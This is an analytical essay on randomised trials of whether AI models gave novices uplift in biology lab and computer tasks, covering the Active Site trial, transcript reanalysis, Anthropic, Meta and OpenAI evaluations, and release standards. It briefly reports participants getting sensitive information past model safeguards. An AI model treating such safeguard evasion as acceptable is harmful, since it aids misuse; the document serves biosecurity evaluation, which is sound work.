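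Heavier use did not significantly predict success either. But participants chose how to use the models, and a participant whose cells keep dying has more reason to send photographs than one whose cells are thriving. Sending photographs could therefore help and still show no correlation with success. The data rule out only a strong, simple link in which each extra hour with the chatbot brings a better result.

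The participants' opinions are more informative. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work.

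Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. For work such as handling cells without contaminating them, a video of someone doing it may teach more than any written explanation. If so, the internet was already sufficient for at least part of the task. But the AI group had models from three companies and rated YouTube above each individual model, so their ratings don't show that YouTube was more helpful than all the models together.

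### Which task went wrong

The trial's planned effect was based on pilot simulations that included an estimate for each core task. Comparing those estimates with the results shows on which tasks the expected uplift did not appear.

| Core task | Expected success, internet only | Expected success, with AI | Actual success, internet only | Actual success, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
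| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

The AI group's lead in growing cells was nearly three times what the researchers had planned for. They had expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, by 27 percentage points, but the AI group finished slightly behind on that task.

Active Site attributes the low success rates in both groups to difficult tasks, a short timetable and participants with no laboratory background. Those factors don't explain why AI failed to help with assembling DNA. In the internet-only group, 18% succeeded at this, so the AI group had plenty of room to do better, and a doubling would have been visible.

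Assembling DNA also involves more desk work than the other two tasks. Before any hands-on work began, participants had to work out from the sequences which pieces of DNA fit together and then choose a method for joining them. Hong and colleagues found that the models readily gave people step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told a reporter that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026).

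### The transcript analysis

The trial's null result started an argument about its cause. Some people took it as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't pass on. Others thought that the models of mid-2025 were just not good enough yet. To find out, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND went back to the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

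They started with the desk-based part of the DNA task because models should be able to help with it and the participants' laboratory notebooks record what each person decided. Participants had 17 pieces of DNA and needed only a few of them. In the trial's own records, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 of them requested the correct ones, and only 12 of those 56 produced the correct DNA. On those numbers, nearly four in five people who had the right plan failed at the lab work, which looks like strong evidence for the tacit-knowledge explanation.

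But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. So Rodriguez and colleagues recorded which pieces each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Took part | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method of joining them | 29 |
| Produced the correct DNA | 12 |

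So 27 people had used the wrong pieces, and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, which puts the success rate in the lab as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The reanalysis attributes much of the failure to planning instead of lab work, and planning is where a model's advice should matter most.

Better advice could have made a large difference to the trial's result. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen the right pieces and the right method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12, compared with 14 in the internet-only group. The resulting risk ratio of about 1.8 would have been significant on the trial's own test.

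This estimate is optimistic because people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than those who did not. If the people who chose wrongly had been corrected and then succeeded at half the rate of those who chose correctly, the AI group would have had about 18 successes and a risk ratio of about 1.3. Hands-on skill also remained a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

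The counts in the table also cover only the AI group. The internet-only group had to choose from the same pieces, and its members may have made as many mistakes. The counts therefore show that the models failed to help with a step where they could have helped, but not that they caused mistakes people would otherwise have avoided.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that the older models handled poorly written prompts much worse. The second finding makes it harder to separate a model that gives bad advice from a user who fails to draw out good advice, because the same vague question may get a wrong answer from one model and a right answer from its successor. In that case, either telling participants to write better prompts or giving them a better model could fix the failure.

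They conclude that a future trial with newer models could find more uplift. That seems right for the DNA task, and the reason is specific enough to test. The argument is weaker for the whole sequence of tasks, because correct advice about which DNA pieces to use doesn't help a novice whose cells die. Even a novice who gets the right answer has to believe it and carry it out, and only a new trial can measure how often that happens.

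### Four times as accurate at a computer

Zhang and colleagues published their study in the same month as the Active Site trial and found what looks like the opposite result. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). All the tasks were on a computer. They came from eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, which included multiple-choice questions and long projects that required programming.

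Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did the long projects, usually one each, either with or without AI. Participants with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also available in the Active Site trial.

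The alternating design is sensible because each person serves as their own comparison. But the results for most of the question sets depend on how ten particular people use chatbots, however many questions they answered. Some participants also had experience writing prompts or testing AI models, which may have made them better than the average novice at getting help from a chatbot.

The blog post *Novice Uplift?* criticises how the result has been reported. It notes that the success rates behind the headline were about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so the novices with AI still got most questions wrong. It adds that the only task that truly tested dual-use ability (skills with both peaceful and harmful uses) gave the noisiest results.

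The headline figure of 4.16 also doesn't match the two rates. Dividing 17% by 5% gives 3.4, and rounding can't explain the difference. The odds ratio at these rates is about 3.9, which could be 4.16 before rounding, so the headline figure may be an odds ratio or come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between questions. "Four times as accurate" may therefore somewhat overstate the rise in the success rate.

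A score of 17% is less poor than it looks, because trained people also do badly on these questions. Hindustan Times reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, leading experts averaged 22%, while novices with AI scored 28%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The comparison slightly favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. Scale AI, the company that led the study, says in its summary that a chatbot can sometimes approximate years of biology study in hours. That fairly describes scores on such questions, but doing an experiment takes more than answering questions about it.

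Refusals had little effect, since nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. RAND's teams had a very different experience two years earlier.

One of the tasks, an advanced problem in virus design, shows how researchers can unintentionally reduce the uplift a study finds. Zhang and colleagues gave every novice, including those without AI, the published paper on which the problem was based. This removed much of the searching that a chatbot would have done for them, and the researchers acknowledge that it probably narrowed the difference between the groups. A null result on that task would have meant that the internet-only group already had what it needed.

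### Worse than the model alone

Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than the novices using them. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without a human, about twice the novices' 28%. Part of that gap arises because the novices had older models, but the study also found a gap for models its participants could use.

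Participants could have matched the model's score by copying its answer every time. They may have scored lower because they asked incomplete questions, rejected correct answers, or consulted several models and trusted the wrong one. Suppose a model is right half the time and a novice alone is right 5% of the time. If the novice submits the model's answer to half the questions, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and their own answer to the rest, they will score 27.5% on average, compared with 50% if they always submitted the model's answer.

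The researchers conclude that participants did not get the best performance out of the models. Hong and colleagues suggest the same cause for the Active Site trial, where participants had four hours of training in using AI. Poor elicitation reduced a large uplift in the computer-based study, and it may have helped to eliminate a modest one in the laboratory, where other obstacles were greater.

### How both results can be true

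The two studies' results are closer than "no significant uplift" and "four times as accurate" suggest. The gain on the computer tasks was about 12 percentage points (from 5% to 17%). In the Active Site trial, the AI group's success rate at growing cells was about 14 points higher (69% versus 55%). The second ratio is only 1.25 because most people succeeded without AI, which made a fourfold rise impossible.

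That does not account for the whole difference. The top of the Active Site trial's interval for a typical laboratory task is 2.62, just below the interval for the computer tasks. The comparison is rough, because the two intervals come from different methods and the headline figure for the computer tasks may not be a risk ratio, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

The study found little uplift largely because its tasks were laboratory work. When the task is to answer a question, the model's reply can be the finished product, but in a laboratory the novice still has to understand the reply, find the right materials, carry out the instructions with unpractised hands, notice if something goes wrong, and describe the problem accurately in the next question. An error at any of these steps can waste several days, and the participants had only eight weeks.

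But the transcripts show that the division between computer tasks and laboratory tasks is too simple. Choosing the DNA pieces was a computer task, and the models failed to get many novices through it, even though similar models did well on test questions about designing experiments. In the trial, unlike in a test, participants had to decide what to tell the model. The resulting gap between test and trial performance can persist after novices get better at handling equipment, and a model that copes with incomplete questions would narrow it even if their laboratory skills didn't improve.

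Both studies can be right about what they measured. Mid-2025 models helped novices answer hard biology questions much better, but helped them little in completing a long laboratory project. A risk estimate needs both results. Using only the fourfold figure assumes that better answers lead to success in the laboratory, and using only the null result assumes that later models will make the same mistakes as the models in that trial.

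### Tests of models and trials with people

It is still unclear whether knowledge tests or laboratory trials better predict what people will achieve with a model in practice. Hong and colleagues argue that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much a model helps in a laboratory, and that AI developers need to check their safety assessments in the physical world. But they write that their trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could do, and they warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

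Zhang and colleagues argue that a test in which a model answers each question once could underestimate how much models help people, because a person can question several models for hours and refine a plan, or overestimate it, because people use the models badly. In their own study, the second effect was often stronger. They would keep tests of models, but recommend also running long, interactive studies with people.

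For tasks on a computer, the model's score when working alone is a reasonable guide to what a user could achieve by relying on it fully, though a skilled person may do better by correcting its mistakes. The average result of novices in a trial is a guide to what ordinary people currently get out of the model. An attacker who is more patient and better at using AI than the average volunteer will probably fall between the two. For laboratory work, the model's score is a much looser guide, because nobody has measured how often people can turn a correct answer into a successful experiment.

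If this is right, a wide gap between the model's score and the users' results is in itself a reason for caution, because people could achieve more with the same model by learning to use it better. A narrow gap, with both the model and its users doing badly, would be more reassuring, because users would have little to gain from practice.

Trials are also slower than written tests, which companies can run on a new model within days. According to METR, the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and the main obstacle was finding people who could run such an operation well, rather than money. METR also describes teaching novices to get the best out of new models as an unsolved problem for future trials.

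The transcript analysis suggests an option between the two. Researchers could collect the questions novices asked during a trial, including the vague and incomplete ones, and put them to each new model. Experts would then judge whether the answers were correct. This would show fairly cheaply whether the mistakes behind a null result had disappeared. Finding out whether novices would act on the better advice, and have the manual skill to carry it out, would still require running the trial again.

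## How long a null result holds

A null result about AI describes particular models at a particular time, and AI companies replace their models every few months. If novices in the Active Site trial chose the wrong DNA pieces partly because the models gave them bad advice, novices with better models might do better. Active Site calls its study a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and has committed to repeating it. Until somebody does, readers have to judge how well its result applies to newer models.

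### From data to publication

The timeline below shows the models that Hong and colleagues gave participants, followed by the main models Anthropic has released since.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | The trial starts. The AI group has Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 series |
| 7 August 2025 | Participants get GPT-5, on day 28 of 39 |
| 18 August 2025 | Participants get Claude Opus 4.1, on day 35 |
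| 22 August 2025 | Last session |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Early February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 18 February 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish their results |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 |

The AI group had GPT-5 for at most 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for five. The result therefore mostly concerns the models available in June and is weak evidence about GPT-5, even though the trial formally included it. Anthropic had already released two newer Opus models when the results came out, 180 days after the last session. By October 2026 the data were more than 13 months old.

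The 2024 studies are much older. OpenAI published its GPT-4 study at the end of January 2024, more than ten months after releasing the model. RAND's report on attack planning came out the same month and covered models from 2023.

Medicine has the same problem on a larger scale. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records on language models in healthcare, published from January 2023 to June 2026. Where a study named its model, they measured the time between the model's release and the study's publication. The average gap rose from about four months at the start of the period to about 18 at the end. The median gap was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints (papers released before peer review).

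Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials lag behind current models more because of which model researchers choose than because trials take a long time. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% had tested a family that its developer no longer updated. Among studies of families still under development, randomised trials were no further behind than other kinds of study, although that comparison included only 22 trials. The team recommends that researchers commit to the newest model available when they register a trial, or design the trial so that they can swap the model.

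The Active Site trial did the second of these, which is partly why its newest model was only about six months old at publication. But its result is an average over a changing set of models, so nobody can attribute it to any one of them.

### What goes out of date

The estimate of how much AI helped goes out of date faster than the rest of the study. It remains a correct description of what happened in the summer of 2025, but each new model makes it a poorer guide to what a novice could do today.

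The internet-only group's result should last longer, because what a novice can learn from web pages and videos in eight weeks doesn't depend on which chatbots existed in 2025. METR notes that before the trial, people disagreed widely about how much novices could learn this way. Few novices finished the core tasks without AI, but more than half grew human cells, a skill many people had thought required a mentor.

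Another team could reuse a study's tasks, success criteria and blinded assessment to test newer models. The team would still need its own internet-only group, because comparing an AI group from 2027 with an internet-only group from 2025 would mix the effect of the AI with differences in the recruits, the staff and the laboratory.

Repeated trials would also give a more precise estimate of the success rate without AI. If four trials of this size gave the same result, they would have 20 successes in 304 people, and the range for the true rate would narrow from about 3–14% to about 4–10%. Results from the AI groups would be harder to pool, because each group would have had different models.

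### Does a better model overturn the null?

People often argue that the null result no longer holds because models have improved since mid-2025. That is a reasonable argument that the trial has become a poor guide to current models, but concluding that current models give novices substantial uplift requires several more premises.

The premise that models have improved is broadly true, but a newer model isn't always more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which came out the month before. Test scores don't rise steadily either. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, Claude Mythos Preview 0.81 and Claude Mythos 5 0.77. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skip details the marking scheme rewards, and doesn't consider it a real decline. Ho and Berg point out that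 models have also come close to full marks on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind, so those tests can no longer show much improvement. The best evidence of relevant progress is that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the trial's transcripts.

The argument also assumes that better scores lead to more help for novices. This assumption failed in 2025, when models that already beat most virologists on troubleshooting questions didn't produce the uplift forecasters expected, so even higher scores are not enough to predict a different result. But one trial with nine successes can't show that scores never matter. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic says that AI abilities in real-world use tend to lag behind performance on well-defined tests, and that it gives impressive test results less weight for that reason.

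Users may also become more skilled. Hong and colleagues expect novices to get better at getting help from AI as they become familiar with it. In their trial, previous experience with AI did not significantly change its effect on the task of growing cells (p = 0.12), but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Other companies also build tools on top of a model, and METR points out that this can take months. A null result can therefore go out of date even for the models that the researchers tested.

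Safeguards, by contrast, could make a null result hold longer for the product people can buy than for the underlying model. Unlike the trial's participants, ordinary customers usually get models with filters that block dangerous answers, and companies have been strengthening those filters. Anthropic released the model behind Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that restrict advanced biology and pass blocked requests to an Opus model. On some questions, a novice with an ordinary account in 2026 may get less help than the trial's participants got in 2025. The null result for the product would not apply to an attacker who finds a way round the filters.

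The internet-only group's tools change as well. Anthropic compares AI with the internet because it regards the internet as "the most easily accessible alternative". That was a natural choice in 2023, but search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Hong and colleagues had to block these answers to keep the internet-only group free of AI. The more widespread such answers become, the less that group resembles people outside the trial. If researchers stopped blocking them, both groups might become much more successful while the gap between them stayed small, giving another null result even though the risk had risen.

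Together, these premises justify treating the trial's interval as too narrow for current models, mainly at the upper end, because there are more reasons to expect uplift to have increased than decreased. Finding out how much uplift there is now requires testing people again.

### Anthropic's trials with people

Anthropic has published the longest series of such tests. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* compared seven AI developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta had run trials with earlier models, so the comparison apparently covered only recent models.

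The series includes two different tasks. In the planning trial for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, people without specialist training scored 63% on average. For later models, Anthropic has reported a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons, write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. With Mythos Preview, they scored an average of 0.64 out of 1. This is close to the 63% from a year earlier, but the people and the task were different.

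The marking scheme for the virus protocol lists 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The table shows the results for the people who had each model.

| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Score as a multiple of the internet-only group's | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
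| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | about 1.4 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 0.64 | about 1.7 | 4.3 |

The last two multiples come from dividing each score by 0.37, the average score of the six people who had only the internet. Opus 4.5 was used by 10 people, Opus 4.6 by 10 and Mythos Preview by 12.

We can't safely conclude from these results that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than the older Opus 4.5, or that Mythos Preview raised scores by a smaller factor than Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic warns that the time allowed may explain some of the differences. Its report on Opus 4.6 also gives 0.61 for Opus 4.5, while its original report on Opus 4.5 gave 0.67. Part of the fall in the multiple from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview comes from a stronger internet-only group in the Mythos Preview trial, since the one in the Opus 4.5 trial scored only about 0.34.

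The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, because both groups had 16 hours spread over three days. Average critical failures fell from 6.6 to 4.3, which suggests the newer model gave better help, though different people took part in each group. Anthropic reports that nobody produced a complete protocol, and that all but two participants had at least four critical failures. It also ran Mythos Preview five times without a human participant, and these runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as participants using the model.

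Anthropic also changed its warning threshold. For Opus 4.5, it registered in advance that a score more than twice the internet-only group's, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. The model narrowly missed both. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the limit was 1.8 critical failures. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the older criterion but was far from the newer one. Anthropic had called the earlier thresholds highly conservative and said it might update them. Even so, a reader who checks only whether each model crossed its threshold would miss an improvement that would have met the older criterion.

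By June 2026 the design had changed again, and Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 no longer listed the virus protocol trial. It described five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and someone experienced with language models, that planned catastrophic scenarios. Every plan had critical gaps. In another exercise, six biologists each worked with an AI expert to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Three were general microbiologists and three were specialists in plant disease. Two of the generalists' teams did better than all three specialists' teams. Every team had Mythos 5, so the exercise measures how well the model made up for missing specialist knowledge, not uplift over the internet.

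Larger trials would help, but they take time. MCNAIR notes in its review of the next model, Mythos 5.1, that Anthropic's human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. It also warns that slow evaluations that depend on expert judgement may become outdated as models improve faster.

None of Anthropic's later trials can show whether the Active Site result still holds, because they tested trained biologists writing protocols, while Active Site tested novices in a laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did study novices. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that those with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus. This agrees with the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on computer tasks, but neither study included laboratory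 work. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial, or any other controlled laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models.

### Software developers a year later

Researchers have repeated a trial in at least one other field, software development. In July 2025, METR published a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use the AI tools of early 2025 (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

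METR began a second round in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither estimate is statistically significant, but the change from the slowdown found in the first trial matters more. Counting the trials by their verdicts, as one slowdown and one null result, would obscure that change. If the estimates for the original and returning developers were independent, they would differ by a little over two standard errors, which chance alone would seldom produce.

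METR considered the new estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they chose. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have attracted different people. Since developers probably held back the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, the estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. METR concluded that AI probably did speed developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only weak evidence of how much.

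The claim that AI slows experienced developers down was out of date within about a year, and the trial meant to update it was harder to run because the tools had become more useful. A repeat of the Active Site trial could have the same difficulty. Students who use a chatbot every day may not agree to spend eight weeks without one, or may drop out when they learn they are in the group without one. Dropout was almost equal in the two groups in 2025, but a large difference in a repeat would create a selection problem like METR's.

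### Forecasts for a repeat, and what regular trials would cost

In the 2025 Active Site trial, 5.2% of the AI group finished the three core tasks. After learning the trial's results, forecasters estimated what a repeat with newer models would find. According to Parry and colleagues, the median forecast was 7% for a 2026 repeat (the middle half of forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%) and 11% for a 2030 repeat (8% to 15%).

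These forecasts are probably anchored to the result the forecasters had just seen. Before they saw that result, the median forecast for 2025 was 27%. The range of 6% to 7.5% measures how closely the forecasters agreed, and it is much narrower than the range of results a trial could produce. If the true success rate is 7%, chance alone will typically move the result for a group of 77 people by about three percentage points in either direction.

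The transcript analysis gives some reason to expect more than 7%. In the 2025 trial, 12 people in the AI group assembled the DNA correctly, and four of them finished all three core tasks. By the rough estimates in the previous section, correct advice about the DNA pieces might have raised the 12 to between 18 and 25. If a third of those people had finished all three tasks, as in the trial, between six and eight would have succeeded, or about 8% to 11%. Fixing one kind of mistake could be enough to reach the forecast for 2030. Like the earlier estimates, this one is generous, because the people helped by better advice would probably have been weaker at the laboratory work than the original 12.

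A repeat of the same size would be unlikely to detect a rise like that. If the internet-only group's true rate stays at 6.6%, a trial needs at least 500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11%, and around 50,000 for a rise to 7%. With about 75 people in each group, a trial would have that 80% chance only if AI added roughly 15 percentage points, which METR's post gives as an example of a larger effect. If the forecasters are right, the next trial will probably produce another null result, and readers may wrongly conclude that nothing has changed.

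In that post, Luca Righetti proposes running randomised trials about every six months, and more often later. Companies would still run benchmarks on each new model, and the trials would show how well those benchmarks predict what people can do. He accepts that running a trial for every model is unrealistic, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He counts four major model launches during the Active Site trial. A single trial could test several models together.

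The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million. METR compares the trial's cost with estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, both sets of biology questions. Righetti suggests that AI companies could share the cost of trials, or that government institutes could run them. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model costs little once a team has recruited its participants. A trial with 500 people in each group would still cost considerably more, since each participant in the 2025 trial was paid for up to 156 hours in the laboratory.

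If researchers ran a trial every six months, the latest published results would cover models that were eight to 14 months old, assuming the models were new when each trial began, the trial lasted two months, and publication took six more. Cutting the time to publication to two months would reduce that range to four to ten months. Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting participants and give them new models as companies release them. That would shorten the delay further, but each model would have fewer participants, and the groups are already small.

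The proposal also depends on companies being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds after release that a model gives dangerous uplift, the company can strengthen the safeguards if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download. Righetti therefore limits his proposal to releases that companies can reverse to a meaningful degree, and excludes cases where the possible harm between trials would be intolerable. A model that anyone can download would need a trial before its release.

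## Uplift not shown and uplift not ruled out: how developers decide

A trial large enough to measure a modest uplift needs hundreds of people and many months, but AI companies usually want to release a finished model within weeks. So they decide on unclear evidence, and the decision depends heavily on what they assume by default.

Companies have used two standards of proof. Under what we call the "shown" standard, a company treats a model as safe until a study shows uplift. Under the "ruled-out" standard, it treats the model as dangerous until a study shows that any uplift is below a limit the company set. The shown standard uses an ordinary significance test, and the ruled-out standard uses a one-sided equivalence test.

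Suppose a trial estimates a risk ratio of 1.4 with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6, which is close to what Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, and the company developing the model thinks a doubling of novices' success would be dangerous. The interval includes 1, so the trial has not shown uplift. If the company acts only when uplift has been shown, it releases the model as it is. The interval also includes 2, so the trial has not ruled out a dangerous uplift. If the company acts unless dangerous uplift has been ruled out, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.

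How strict the ruled-out standard is depends on the limit the company sets. If the company had set the limit at 3, the same trial would have satisfied both standards.

### How a weak study affects the decision

If the company repeats this trial with four times as many people and gets 1.4 again, the interval narrows to between 1.02 and 1.9. The company can no longer release the model under the shown standard, because the larger trial shows uplift. It can now release the model under the ruled-out standard, because the trial also shows that the uplift is less than two-fold. If the repeat trial has a quarter as many people as the original and the estimate is still 1.4, the interval runs from 0.4 to 4.9. The shown standard still allows release, even though the data fit a nearly five-fold uplift.

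The table gives the approximate chance that a trial of each size would let a company release a model without extra safeguards, both for a model that truly doubles success and for one that makes no difference. The limit for the ruled-out standard is again a doubling.

| Size of trial | Model doubles success, "shown" standard | Model doubles success, "ruled-out" standard | Model makes no difference, "shown" standard | Model makes no difference, "ruled-out" standard |
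|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the original | 81% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 19% |
| Original | 42% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 58% |
| Four times the original | 1% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 99% |

A company whose model doubles success therefore gains from running a small trial if the standard is whether uplift has been shown. If uplift must instead be ruled out, a small trial doesn't help that company, and a company with a harmless model has a good reason to pay for a large trial.

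But even a very large trial could appear to rule out an uplift that a patient user would get from the same models, if they refused most questions or participants had too little time to learn how to use them. So the standard requires good elicitation as well as enough participants.

### Llama 3 and "no significant uplift"

Meta's 2024 release of Llama 3 was close to a pure case of the shown standard. The release was open-weight, so anyone could download the model's parameters, run the model and modify it.

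*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes a trial in which teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training and others had some scientific or operational experience. The internet-only teams used web resources, while the AI teams also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. The model in OpenAI's GPT-4 study had less to work with, because OpenAI had switched off its tools for security reasons.

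Specialists scored each plan on four stages of an attack, for qualities such as accuracy, detail and probability of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts compare and revise their judgements, and Meta pooled the results into one score per plan. Meta reported "no significant uplift in performance related to usage of the Llama 3 model". After checking this with specialists, it judged that there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would increase the risk of biological or chemical attacks.

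A finding of "no significant uplift" supports a conclusion of "low risk" only if the trial could have detected a dangerous uplift. Meta wrote that a power analysis ensured that the sample in a preliminary study was large enough. But its account doesn't give the number of teams, the size of effect the study was designed to detect, or a confidence interval. Without the effect size, readers can't tell whether the study was large enough to detect a dangerous uplift. For example, the original trial in the table above would almost always detect a five-fold uplift, but would detect a 1.5-fold uplift only about a quarter of the time.

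Meta also reported no significant uplift when it analysed the two sizes of Llama 3 separately, or the biological and chemical scenarios separately. This adds little reassurance, because each subgroup has fewer teams than the whole trial and is therefore less likely to produce a significant result.

The account also doesn't specify whether the AI teams' models still had their safety training. This matters for an open-weight release because people who download the model can try to train away its refusals.

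The same report describes a hacking study in which Meta asked 62 of its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security, to attempt one challenge with only the internet, then a different one with both the internet and Llama 3. Meta found "insignificant uplift" for both groups. Everyone used Llama 3 on the second challenge, so practice could have made it look more useful than it was, but a harder second challenge could have hidden a real benefit.

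Meta's conclusion about Llama 3 may have been correct. But its published assessment of chemical and biological risk relied entirely on the human trial and the specialists' opinion, and Meta didn't publish enough for readers to tell how large an uplift the trial ruled out.

### Safeguards without proof of uplift

Anthropic had written the ruled-out standard into its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force in 2025, the company had to strengthen protections if a model reached a capability threshold or if it had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it wrote that it did not know whether the model needed the stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but was applying them anyway.

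To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that read questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the model was close enough that the company could not rule out the risk, though it was not claiming to know that the model was risky. In that situation, he said, Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution".

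The human trial mattered to this decision because its result was so close to Anthropic's limit, but it was one piece of evidence among several. Anthropic later gave the broader reason that, because of better performance across its evaluations, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds develop such weapons.

Under the shown standard, a company that treated any significant uplift as dangerous would also have added safeguards for Opus 4, because the trial did show uplift over the internet, by the rough interval in an earlier section. The company would probably have had to add them for weaker models too. The ruled-out standard is more lenient when a trial is precise and the uplift is real but below the limit.

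OpenAI took a year and a half to reach a similar position. In January 2024 it described its GPT-4 study as showing "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. The company had already released GPT-4, so the study played no part in the release decision. OpenAI presented the study as an early version of a "tripwire", a test that would signal the need for caution and further testing, and wrote that nobody yet knew how large an effect should trigger it.

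In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer for the user. OpenAI classified it as "High" in biology and chemistry, its category for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company said it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, and called the classification precautionary.

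According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. The article quotes Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm but believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without such measures.

OpenAI's short statement of the decision mentions no trial with people. A small trial with a null result would not have changed the decision, because the company was already acting without proof of uplift. Only a trial that set a low enough upper bound on the uplift could have justified a lower classification.

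The newsletter AI Lab Watch noted in *ChatGPT Agent* that the new system performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. If so, the classification changed more because OpenAI judged unclear evidence differently, or because the system had new tools, than because test scores jumped. The following month, OpenAI used the same wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's approach to ChatGPT agent and recommended that other developers also classify models as High before they have definitive evidence.

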